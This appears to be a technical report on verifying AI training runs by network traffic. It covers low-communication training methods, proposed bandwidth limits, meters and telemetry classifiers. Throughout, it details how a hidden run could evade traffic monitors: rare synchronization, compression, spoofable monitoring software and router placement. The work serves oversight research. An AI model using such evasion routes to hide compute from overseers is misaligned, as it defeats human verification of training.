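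Decoupled DiLoCo, which a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research published in April 2026, is meant to make training more reliable by letting the copies proceed without waiting for one another. *Agora* (2026) notes that the Llama 3.1 405B run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and in ordinary training one failed device can stop all the others. Google's method divides the accelerators into independent groups called learners. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from the learners that are ready, combines them and sends back the updated fragment. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens.

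Google's experiments used 24 fragments and H = 24, so a learner normally sends one fragment and receives one at every step. For the 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per value, that is 0.67 GB each way per step, or 16 GB over 24 steps. In a ring of eight, each copy would send 28 GB. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which add up the fragments among themselves. Accelerator counters don't include that traffic.

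The link between the accelerator and its host carries much more traffic than the network does. After each step, the software copies the learner's whole updated model into host memory so the syncer can take whichever fragment it needs. For the example model, that would be 16 GB per step, 24 times what goes over the network. A counter on this link would therefore still track the number of steps. A verifier who mistook the copies for the gradient traffic of a large ring would infer a model of 4 billion parameters, half the real size.

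The number of exchanges is also harder to predict because it depends on which learners are working and how fast they run. In one test, Google combined two generations of TPU that ran at different speeds. When the syncer proceeded as soon as one learner was ready, it synchronized much more often than when it waited briefly for others.

### Variable intervals and partial exchanges

With some newer methods, a declared value of H is not enough to predict the total. One of these, AutoLoCo, chooses the interval during training. After each exchange, the software measures how far the copies have moved and how well their changes agree. It tries a longer interval if they agree closely and shortens the interval if they diverge. He, Zhang and colleagues (*AutoLoCo*, 2026) tested the method on models of 215 million and 8 billion parameters, and report 27 percent fewer exchanges than with DiLoCo. The prover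 could not state the total in advance, so the verifier would need a log of the intervals.

*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) changes the timing of exchanges but not their volume. It overlaps each exchange completely with the next set of local steps by alternating between two versions of the parameters. The copies still exchange one pseudo-gradient every H steps, but computation no longer pauses for it. A verifier could no longer use those pauses as a sign of synchronization, but the formula for the total volume would remain correct. The tests went up to 500 million parameters and 16 copies.

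*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) changes the volume of each exchange by replacing some or all of the averaging over all copies of the model with averaging between random pairs, in which each copy sends its full set of values to one partner. It also splits synchronization into an exchange of parameters, which runs alongside training, and an exchange of pseudo-gradients, which training has to wait for.

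| Method, 8-billion-parameter model, 8 copies, two-byte values | Sent by each copy per round |
|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 28 GB |
| Parameters averaged over all copies, no second exchange | 28 GB |
| Parameters and pseudo-gradients both averaged in pairs | 32 GB |
| Parameters averaged over all copies, pseudo-gradients in pairs | 44 GB |

A verifier who knew H and the model's size but not the mixing scheme could therefore be wrong by more than half. Pairwise exchanges help the verifier in one way, because each sends exactly S regardless of the number of copies.

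### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

The first large demonstration was INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained in October and November 2024 on servers spread over three continents. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model with seven times as many parameters and calls its training the largest collaborative run of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part. A validator tested participants' updates and chose which ones to use.

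| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Participants contributing at once | up to 14 | up to 20 |
| Accelerators per participant | 8 H100 | at least 8 B200 |
| Synchronization interval (H) | 100 | 30 |
| Computation between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time per exchange | about 8 minutes worldwide | 70 seconds |
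| Sent by each participant per exchange | 18.6 GB | 2.0 GB |
| Received by each participant per exchange | 18.6 GB | 37 GB |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

The byte figures follow from the published settings, with 14 participants for INTELLECT-1 and 20 for Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-1 used a ring with one byte per value. Training took roughly 93,000 steps and 930 exchanges, so a server that took part throughout would have sent at most about 17 TB. New servers also had to download the current model and optimizer state from another participant. At 12 bytes per parameter, this download is 120 GB, more than a server sends in six exchanges. A verifier can no longer ignore such transfers when synchronization is this rare.

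Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo with sparsification, quantization and error feedback. It divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest from each. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore takes 112 bytes, 146 times smaller than at four bytes per value and 73 times smaller than at two. Compression reduced traffic more than rare synchronization did, since H was only 30.

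Each participant uploaded its 2 GB update to a cloud storage service and downloaded the updates of all the others, instead of adding them up in a ring. The run took about 5,500 rounds and averaged 16.9 contributors. A participant present for every round would have uploaded about 11 TB and downloaded about 170 TB. Ordinary training with two-byte gradients in a ring of 17 would have required about 45 PB in each direction. The bytes sent thus fell by a factor of about 4,000, but the bytes received fell by a factor of only about 260, because the storage service did the copying. A rule that counts only the bytes leaving a chip would therefore miss most of the remaining traffic.

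The run also used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but each participant sent fewer bytes. Comparing the runs' byte totals would therefore wrongly rank INTELLECT-1 as the larger run.

Lidin and colleagues give the participants' download limit as 500 megabits per second, but at that speed 37 GB would take about 10 minutes to download, not the reported 70 seconds. A limit of 500 megabytes per second fits the reported time much better, so the published figure needs correcting before a verifier uses it.

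Lidin and colleagues tested several models on the same benchmarks. MMLU covers academic subjects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% | 44.8% |
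| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% | 56.8% |
| LLM360 K2 | one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% | 53.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% | 57.4% |

Covenant-72B is roughly level with the two centralized models, although LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rare synchronization, because the models also differ in data and training recipe. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports an earlier MMLU score of 61.1 percent for the 72-billion-parameter model. Part of the gain over that score may come from the 14 billion tokens of higher-quality data used at the end of the final run.

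Some runs instead divide a single copy of the model among the participants. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public run from 2025 in which participants held different pipeline stages of a 7.5-billion-parameter model. In such runs, activations must travel between participants for every token, so synchronizing rarely cannot remove this traffic.

### The cost in model quality

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and part of their progress cancels out when the software averages them. Suppose two copies each move the same distance from a shared starting point. If they move in the same direction, their average is also that far from the start. If they move at right angles, it is 71 percent as far, and if they move in opposite directions, it is back at the starting point. A longer interval between synchronizations gives the copies more time to diverge.

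More copies make the problem worse. Horoi and colleagues kept the global batch fixed and divided it among the copies. Their 178-million-parameter model had a global batch of about 524,000 tokens, so with 128 copies, each one trained on only two texts of 2,048 tokens per step. Each copy's changes would depend heavily on which texts it received.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) is the main study of how DiLoCo performs at different scales. According to Horoi and colleagues' summary, it found that DiLoCo improves predictably as models grow and, with few copies, can match or beat ordinary data parallelism at equal compute. It also found that adding copies makes the result worse, which Horoi and colleagues consider the method's central weakness. They propose IsoLoCo, which evens out the strength of the different directions in the combined update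 so that a few don't dominate. IsoLoCo produced better models than DiLoCo, by a margin that widened with the number of copies, and came much closer to ordinary training. Because it works on the combined update, it should need no additional traffic.

Google's experiments provide a better-controlled comparison at larger sizes. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks with eight learners and 70.1 percent with ordinary data parallelism. On image benchmarks, the scores were 58.8 and 58.7 percent. Differences this small could be noise. Models of up to 9 billion parameters gave similar results, but frontier models are far larger, and eight is a small number of learners.

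More frequent exchanges do not guarantee a better model. In the test with two generations of TPU, the version that proceeded with the first available learner scored 51.4 percent on text and 25.7 percent on images, while waiting for all eight learners gave 54.4 and 37.6 percent. Adding a short waiting period to the first version raised its scores to 55.3 and 37.0 percent.

Developers have so far chosen intervals well below the maximum. Jaghouar and colleagues called their interval of 100 conservative and presented 500 as possible. Lidin and colleagues used 30 and argue that an interval of 100 harms the model. A verifier might therefore start with a range of about 20 to 100 for a large run that aims for good quality. But a prover who wants to hide a run may accept a worse model and synchronize less often.

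### Meters on accelerators and at site boundaries

Rare synchronization breaks the link between steps and the bytes that travel between copies. It doesn't reduce the traffic inside a copy that occupies several accelerators, because they still have to cooperate at every step. In both of the large runs, each participant trained its copy with FSDP (ZeRO stage 3) on the eight accelerators of a server. With two-byte values and no gradient accumulation, the stage 3 formula gives the following traffic for one participant between two exchanges:

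| | Sent inside the server | Sent to other participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 42 TB | 18.6 GB | 2,300 to 1 |
| Covenant-72B | 91 TB | 2.0 GB | 46,000 to 1 |

Gradient accumulation would raise the internal figures further. Meters on the eight accelerators would therefore show a training run with an ordinary amount of traffic per step. For Covenant-72B, a meter on the site's internet connection would show 2 GB leaving about every 21 minutes. That averages roughly 12 Mbit/s, as much as a few high-definition video streams use.

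A verifier with meters in both places could work out H. If the internal total corresponds to 93,000 steps and the external total to 930 exchanges, H is 100. If the verifier also knows how many tokens the participant processed per step, it can calculate the participant's share of the training compute from the internal total. The sum of all participants' shares is the compute for the whole run, and calculating it doesn't require H. But it does require a meter at every site, including any that the prover has hidden.

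The addresses that a hidden site exchanges data with might not reveal it. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service and never had to contact one another. A record of one site's connections would have shown traffic with a large cloud company, which is common for all kinds of businesses.

Accelerator meters lose their advantage when a whole copy of the model fits on one accelerator. Apart from transfers to and from the host, the meter then records only the rare exchanges between copies, because no traffic passes between accelerators within a copy. A copy fits on one accelerator mainly when the model is small or the accelerator has a lot of memory.

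If a single copy spans several sites, the verifier can again estimate compute from the boundary meter without knowing H, unless the software compresses the activations. In a model of width h, a middle pipeline stage with L layers sends 4h bytes and performs 72h² × L operations per token, or 18 × h × L operations per byte. With eight layers, that ratio is about 590,000 at a width of 4,096 and 2.4 million at a width of 16,384. Wider models send fewer bytes per operation, so splitting a copy across sites becomes more practical over slow links as models grow.

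### Do networking limits still have a use?

The main objection to governing AI through interconnect is that low-communication training weakens such controls. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system for halting dangerous training runs worldwide, so they do not oppose hardware controls in general. But Ansari quotes them as calling the long-term value of networking limits "increasingly questionable" because distributed training is improving so fast. They cite research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

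Ansari describes a proposal to limit chips to less than 1 GB/s outside an authorized pod. Such a limit would hardly have affected Covenant-72B, whose participants computed for 20 minutes at a time. Even if a participant's eight accelerators had to share 1 GB/s, they could have sent their 2 GB in 2 seconds and received their 37 GB in 37 seconds. To make the downloads take as long as the computation, the limit would have to be about 31 MB/s per participant, and better compression could lower that figure further. Ansari points out that nobody has published an analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing.

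One reply is that nobody has publicly shown the method to work at frontier scale. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold and about an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Kryś and colleagues, cited by Ansari, consider it unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. Compute grew eightfold from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, over about 16 months. Ansari also reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, or roughly sixfold over the same period. On these figures the gap has barely narrowed, though two runs are too few to establish a trend. The EU threshold, however, doesn't move with the frontier. Another eightfold increase would take such runs to almost 40 percent of it, and a further one would take them well past it.

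A second reply is that a limit that forces a prover to use many small, separate copies still makes training less efficient, because quality falls as the number of copies grows. The strength of this deterrent depends on whether methods such as IsoLoCo continue to work with larger models. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a simulation study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman (2026) concludes that distributed training could undermine rules based on large clusters unless regulators add other safeguards, such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection.

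The objection is strongest against limits and meters at the boundary of a site or pod, where low-communication training removes most of the traffic. It is weaker against meters on every accelerator, as long as the models are too large for one chip. Ansari also describes Mueller's broader argument that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require control over computing in general. Accelerator meters don't refute that argument, because they work only on chips where the owner or manufacturer has installed them.

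## Separating training from inference by traffic

Low-communication training narrows the gap between training traffic and inference traffic. A verifier who only wants to know whether the chips were used for training, not how large the run was, relies on that gap.

Copies of a finished model have no gradients to share, so each one mainly receives prompts and returns answers. This text is also compact, since 17 bits (about 2 bytes) can identify any token in a vocabulary of 128,000. The accelerators running a single copy still exchange activations, so this difference between training and inference traffic appears only on links between groups of accelerators that can each hold a whole copy.

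Sarbakysh and Moskvin roughly calculate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB at two bytes per value, so with a step time of 10 seconds, each copy of the model would send 134 GB/s and receive as much. If 72 accelerators instead used the model to process 10,000 tokens per second each, the text would amount to 1.4 MB/s, almost 100,000 times less.

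### Three proposed limits

Three proposals set a limit between these two levels. Scher and Thiergart calculated theirs in 2024, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose theirs from experiments. Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, proposed the third in its 2026 design, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Lucid Computing |
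|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators behind each limited link | 128 | 2 | 72 |
| Limit | 1 Mb/s | 1 MB/s, or 2 GB in an hour | 1 Gb/s |
| The same in MB/s | 0.125 | 1, or an average of 0.56 | 125 |
| Limit per accelerator | 1 KB/s | 500 KB/s | 1.7 MB/s |

Scher and Thiergart started from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B. A group of 16 accelerators could read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, so a pod of 128 might read 40,000, which would take 85 KB/s at 17 bits per token. Writing answers is slower and needs only 17 KB/s.

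For training, they began with the ordinary exchange of 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. They then assumed a prover could make exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which leaves 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. The combined factor of 10,000 was speculative in 2024, but Covenant-72B has since cut the bytes sent about 4,000-fold. A limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) is just above the 85 KB/s for inference and would slow the compressed training run about 100-fold.

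Scher and Thiergart also considered a prover who splits one very large model into pipeline stages across 128 pods. With a hidden width of 5,000, the limit would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the prover could compress the activations 100-fold. They found that the compressed rate would be about 2,000 times slower than the Llama run's 2.6 million tokens per second.

That comparison overstates how much the limit slows training, because the Llama run trained a much smaller model. If each of the 128 pods held as many parameters as Llama has, the same accelerators would process only about 20,000 tokens per second even without the limit. The limit would then slow training about 16-fold, or 32-fold counting the gradients that each pod sends back.

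Lucid Computing assumes a model with 6 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active for each token. A rack of 72 accelerators could process at most about 450,000 prompt tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB/s, and encryption and packaging might triple it. Images take 50 to 150 bytes per token, so a load with many images could reach 60 MB/s. Lucid Computing recommends about twice that, averaged over 60 seconds.

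### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

The calculated limits differ by a factor of 1,000 per pod and almost 1,800 per accelerator. Nearly all of the difference comes from two assumptions about inference:

| | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per accelerator | 312 | 6,250 | 20 |
| Bytes per token | 2.1 | 133 | 63 |
| Limit divided by highest expected inference traffic | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

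The first ratio reflects different hardware and models. Scher and Thiergart scaled up measurements from a small group of H100s running a dense model, and they call this scaling a major source of error. The second ratio arises because Scher and Thiergart set their limit by counting bare text tokens, while Lucid Computing allowed for images.

Even plain text can take far more than 2 bytes per token. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that services often send each token of an answer in a separate message with an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name. Such a message is about 250 bytes. If 256 accelerators together generate 385,000 tokens per second, the messages total 96 MB/s, or 0.77 Gb/s, while the tokens alone would need less than 1 MB/s.

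These figures suggest that a limit of 1 Mb/s is now too low. At Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rate of 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator, a pod of 128 would need 2.6 MB/s to send bare tokens, about 20 times the limit. Compressed training uses 13.1 MB/s, only five times as much, compared with a factor of 1.5 million in Scher and Thiergart's first comparison. The true gap is uncertain because the 2.6 and 13.1 MB/s figures come from different models, and faster accelerators would also raise the training traffic. With the packaging that Cankaya describes, inference could send more bytes than the compressed training run, so an operator would have to remove the packaging inside the pod, before the text reaches the limited link.

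### The two-server prototype

Of the three, only Sarbakysh and Moskvin have tested their limit. Each of their two servers had two A100 accelerators, which communicated over PCIe because the servers had no NVLink. A small program on each server read the traffic counters and passed the readings to a database, which raised an alarm when traffic exceeded a threshold.

| Workload | Traffic between servers or with users |
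|---|---|
| Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or a smaller mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Text answers from Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB/s |
| Images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Five-second videos | short bursts below 1 MB/s, with long gaps |
| DiLoCo training of the Llama model, H = 500 | mostly none, with peaks of 150 to 200 MB/s |

Ordinary training thus produced about 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference. Video was less of a problem than images because each video takes a long time to compute. But images reached 70 percent of the limit even under a light load, with text and image requests arriving only once every two seconds. A server that generated images twice as fast could set off the alarm without training anything.

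The DiLoCo run also set off the alarm, because its occasional bursts were far above 1 MB/s. Its servers synchronized every 500 steps, but total traffic fell only about 100-fold, from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not explain why the drop was not larger, and they do not give the number of steps in either run.

The formulas from earlier sections predict a larger drop than 500-fold. At the earlier estimate of 36 GB per step, each server would send 18 TB over 500 steps of ordinary training. One DiLoCo exchange between two copies sends 16 GB at two bytes per value, about 1,100 times less. At four bytes per value, it would send 32 GB, about 560 times less.

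The most likely explanation is that the DiLoCo run was longer. At 16 GB per exchange and the stated 500 steps between exchanges, 100 GB corresponds to about six exchanges, or 3,000 steps, compared with an estimated 280 steps for the ordinary run. A DiLoCo run of 280 steps would have ended before its first exchange. A shorter interval between exchanges, or unrelated traffic in the total, could also account for the difference. Without the step counts, the two totals can't be used to calculate how much traffic DiLoCo saves for a given amount of training.

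The test also used DiLoCo without strong compression. The method used for Covenant-72B would shrink each 16 GB exchange to about 0.22 GB. A prover could then spread nine exchanges evenly over an hour and stay below both the 1 MB/s and 2 GB thresholds. A lower threshold might catch this in a pod that serves only text, but not in one that generates images.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their version as "trivially spoofable", since the prover runs the monitoring software on its own servers. The monitor also leaves 15-second gaps between readings and doesn't cover traffic outside the main network card and PCIe. They report that Amodo, which was working on the problem at the same time, has built a limiter that runs on separate network processors. This could make it less dependent on the server's software.

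The models were also small enough to fit on one or two accelerators, and Llama 2 70B ran within a single server. Production systems often split a model across many servers, so the 10 KB/s reading is weak evidence of their internal traffic.

### Lucid Computing's claimed slowdown

Lucid Computing's limit of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) would not slow the compressed Llama run, which needs only 13.1 MB/s. The design is meant to prevent the training of models much larger than those the pods serve. Each pod has just enough memory for inference, and a router assigns every request to a random pod. Web searches and other tools have to run outside the pod.

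The claimed slowdown of at least 350-fold applies to a model with 60 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 480 TB of memory, while a rack has 13.5 TB on its accelerators, or 30.5 TB with the host processors' memory. One copy would therefore occupy at least 16 racks, and activations would have to cross the limited links for every token. The calculation then has three parts:

1. At full speed, each rack in a 16-stage pipeline would have to receive about 12 GB/s of activations and gradients. The limit is 125 MB/s, so training slows down by a factor of about 94.
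2. Only one rack in 16 holds the stage that needs a particular activation. The router picks racks at random, so the prover has to send everything about 16 times, which raises the slowdown to about 1,500.
3. If the prover compresses the activations to a quarter of their size, the slowdown falls to about 370.

The arithmetic is correct under these assumptions, but nobody has built or attacked the system. An AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude produced the analysis, and Lucid Computing has a commercial interest in the result. The analysis also gives a 140-fold slowdown if two unproven techniques work, but the figure in its summary is only 100-fold.

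If the prover can choose which racks share a router, it can put all the racks running the same pipeline stage behind the same router, and random assignment no longer matters. Lucid Computing calculates that the slowdown could then be as low as a factor of 25. It therefore recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

For models that fit in one pod, random routing offers little protection because every pod needs the same update. Lucid Computing leaves such models outside its estimate but says that the router and the limit would still prevent efficient training across pods. Covenant-72B casts doubt on this because each participant could have trained with a connection of about 31 MB/s, a quarter of the limit. A 72-accelerator pod would compute about nine times as fast as a participant with eight accelerators, but it could stay within the limit by exchanging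 updates every 70 steps instead of every 30.

### Combining traffic with other signals

A verifier can also use traffic as one of several clues. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA accelerators provide once per second. Two of the readings are the rates at which the accelerator sends and receives data over PCIe. The others are power, temperature, memory in use, two measures of utilization and two clock speeds.

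Of the 1,404 runs collected on nine accelerator models, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as simulations and video processing. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the non-training samples as training, which could lead to many investigations in a large data center. Its accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised runs, which were of a kind absent from its training data.

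These results don't show how well traffic alone would separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari consider power especially useful, since training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. They also credit the classifier with recognizing NVLink traffic patterns in large training runs, but none of the nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier could only have detected side effects of that traffic. The method also assumes that the prover cannot falsify the readings, and ensuring this would require protected hardware.

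### Loading a model

Some legitimate inference work involves as much traffic as training. The simplest case is loading a model's weights into the accelerators. In the prototype, traffic from loading exceeded 1 MB/s before the first request arrived. At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days.

Scher and Thiergart's high-speed window for loading models might open once every 48 hours. A prover could misuse it to synchronize copies of a model, but the Llama run took about 28,000 steps in 48 hours, and the runs described so far synchronized every 30 to 500 steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that they belong to a permitted model. They also note that loading moves data in only one direction. Separate limits on incoming and outgoing bytes could therefore let a model into a pod without letting the pod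 send gradients out quickly.

### Inference that moves cached state

Inference is harder to tell apart from training when different servers handle its two phases. The model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and decoding needs fast memory, so operators often assign them to separate accelerators. The prefill server must then send the decoding server its KV cache, which contains the attention keys and values for every token of the prompt.

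*Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives the size of the cache as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, a prompt of about 4,000 tokens produces a cache of 1.3 GB, although the text itself would fit in about 8 KB. DeepSeek-V3 stores its keys and values in a compressed form and needs 0.27 GB for the same prompt.

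Researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured how fast servers produce this data. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), they ran several models on servers with eight H200 accelerators and divided the size of the cache by the time prefill took. The result is the bandwidth a server needs if it sends every cache elsewhere. For prompts of 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Gb/s per server | MB/s per server |
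|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 59.9 | 7,490 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.4 | 4,170 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.3 | 1,030 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 4.7 | 580 |
| Kimi Linear | 3.9 | 480 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | 2.6 | 320 |

The last four models are hybrids, in which most layers keep only a small amount of state however long the prompt is. But one server running the hybrid that sends the least data would still exceed Lucid Computing's limit for a whole 72-accelerator pod. A server running MiniMax-M2.5 would send more than twice as much as each server in the prototype's training runs. It could send about 650 TB in a day, and a verifier who mistook that traffic for gradients would infer a large training run.

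Operators have little reason to avoid such transfers. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) calculates that existing data center networks have enough bandwidth for them. A verifier could require prefill and decoding to happen in the same pod, but the pod might then have to be larger. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek spread each decoding unit over 18 servers, or 144 accelerators if each server has eight. That is more than Scher and Thiergart's 128 or Lucid Computing's 72.

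The direction of traffic could also help distinguish training from inference. In inference, prefill servers send caches to decoding servers, whereas copies of a model in training that synchronize by an all-reduce send and receive about equal amounts. Separate totals for bytes sent and received would therefore be better evidence than a combined total. They would be less useful if servers regularly switched between prefill and decoding, because each server's totals could then balance over time.

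### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference in a single run. The model writes answers to many problems, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use separate accelerators for the two jobs. Inference workers write the answers, and trainers update the weights and send them to the workers.

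If the trainers fit in one pod, their gradients never leave it, and the traffic between pods is mainly text and new weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, cite a run by Prime Intellect in which sending the 62 GB of weights of a 32-billion-parameter model to workers in other locations took 14 minutes on average. That is about 74 MB/s, which would set off the prototype's alarm but is within Lucid Computing's limit.

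Newer methods send far less. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the two-byte weights did not change from one training step to the next. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of each weight, but reinforcement learning changes that copy so little per step that the rounded two-byte value rarely changes. A two-byte weight of 1.00, for example, changes only if the update is larger than roughly 0.004. The trainer can therefore send only the changed weights, and the workers still end up with exactly the right model.

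For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced an update from 14 GB to 140 MB. With 50 seconds of computation between updates, the accelerators could stay busy 90 percent of the time on a 0.2 Gb/s connection, whereas full updates required 20 Gb/s. The reduction was consistent across models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and a test over the public internet also reduced the data more than 100-fold. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that often more than 99 percent of weights do not change.

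The table shows how long different transfers would take under each limit.

| Transfer | 1 Mb/s | 1 MB/s | 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B weights (810 GB) | 75 days | 9 days | 1.8 hours |
| DiLoCo exchange for an 8-billion-parameter model, two copies (16 GB) | 36 hours | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| Full weight update, 7 billion parameters (14 GB) | 31 hours | 3.9 hours | 2 minutes |
| KV cache for one prompt to Llama 3 70B (1.3 GB) | 2.9 hours | 22 minutes | 10 seconds |
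| Changed weights only, 7 billion parameters (140 MB) | 19 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 1 second |

At 1 MB/s, the workers could receive new weights every few minutes, and 14 updates in an hour would stay below the 2 GB that triggers the prototype's alarm. Workers can use slightly outdated weights, so the delay would not necessarily stop the run. For a model of this size, only the 1 Mb/s limit would be a serious obstacle. With larger models, updates would take proportionally longer.

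A byte total would also miss much of the compute. Generating answers can take most of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning but adds only text to the traffic between pods. Scher and Thiergart raised the same concern about synthetic training data. If generating that data takes most of the compute for a new model, a limit on gradient traffic leaves that compute unrestricted.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains an existing model further using fewer computing resources than updating all its parameters. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains two small matrices alongside each large one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the two small matrices together have 1/128 as many parameters as the original.

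Sarbakysh and Moskvin name LoRA as a possible weakness of their limit but do not test it. LoRA would shrink the 8-billion-parameter model's gradient from 16 GB to 125 MB if it reduced it by the same factor of 128. Two servers that synchronized at every step would still exceed 2 GB after 16 steps. If they synchronized only every 100 steps, they could train for 1,600 steps before reaching that total.

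Compute falls much less than traffic. The accelerators still perform the full forward pass and propagate gradients back through every layer, so they save only the calculation of gradients for the original parameters, about a third of the work. A verifier who applied the usual relation between bytes and compute would therefore underestimate the compute of such a run by a factor of about 85.

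## Checking a declared training run against its byte total

A byte total alone fits many training runs, because the verifier doesn't know the batch size, the gradient format or how often the copies synchronized. The prover can supply these facts in a declaration. The verifier then calculates how many bytes the declared run should have sent and compares the result with the counters.

Baker and colleagues split checking declarations into two tasks. The verifier must establish that the declared work happened as described, and that the chips did no other large-scale work. A byte total helps somewhat with the first task and much less with the second.

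### What the prover has to declare

The table lists the facts the verifier needs, with values for an invented run.

| Fact | Invented run |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion, all used for every token |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion |
| Global batch | 4 million tokens |
| Layout | 1,024 accelerators in servers of eight, one model copy on each, ordinary data parallelism |
| Gradient format | 2 bytes per value |
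| Synchronization interval (H) | 1 |
| Addition in switches | none |
| Other traffic | one 96 GB checkpoint every 1,000 steps |
| Chips and period | serial numbers, start and end times |

These few numbers are much less than the model weights, data and code that Baker and colleagues want declared, but the verifier needs them before the prover sees the counters. Otherwise, the prover could choose a batch size, format and interval that match the byte total. Shavit suggests that chips log a hash of the training settings and data at the start of a run. This short fingerprint changes if the settings or data change, so the prover could not alter the declaration later unnoticed.

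Shavit also warns that a prover could report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. The byte check would miss this. If the prover declared the invented run as ten runs of 25,000 steps, the verifier would predict 0.8 PB for each, and the counter readings would match. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random parameters generated from a short seed, which the verifier can check.

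### Predicting and comparing

One trillion tokens in batches of 4 million take 250,000 steps, and the training compute is 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. With a two-level exchange, each accelerator should send:

| | NVLink | Network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per step | 28 GB | 3.97 GB | 31.97 GB |
| Whole run | 7.00 PB | 0.99 PB | 7.99 PB |

Next, the verifier subtracts known header and checkpoint traffic from the readings. InfiniBand headers add about 6 TB to each accelerator's network count. The 250 checkpoints add 24 TB, but only to the accelerator that writes them, so its count will be noticeably higher than the others unless the verifier subtracts them. The verifier also checks the PCIe counters for data that left by another route.

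The verifier could measure the bytes per step while the prover runs the declared software, rather than rely on formulas. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a similar reference based on the electric current of a single accelerator. A model fitted only to recordings of permitted work detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used one chip and a small model, so it provides no evidence about gradient traffic, but its failures are relevant to any measured reference. The monitor raised constant alarms when the recordings left out a type of permitted work, which made the problem obvious, but it could miss hidden training without raising any alarm if the recordings included training.

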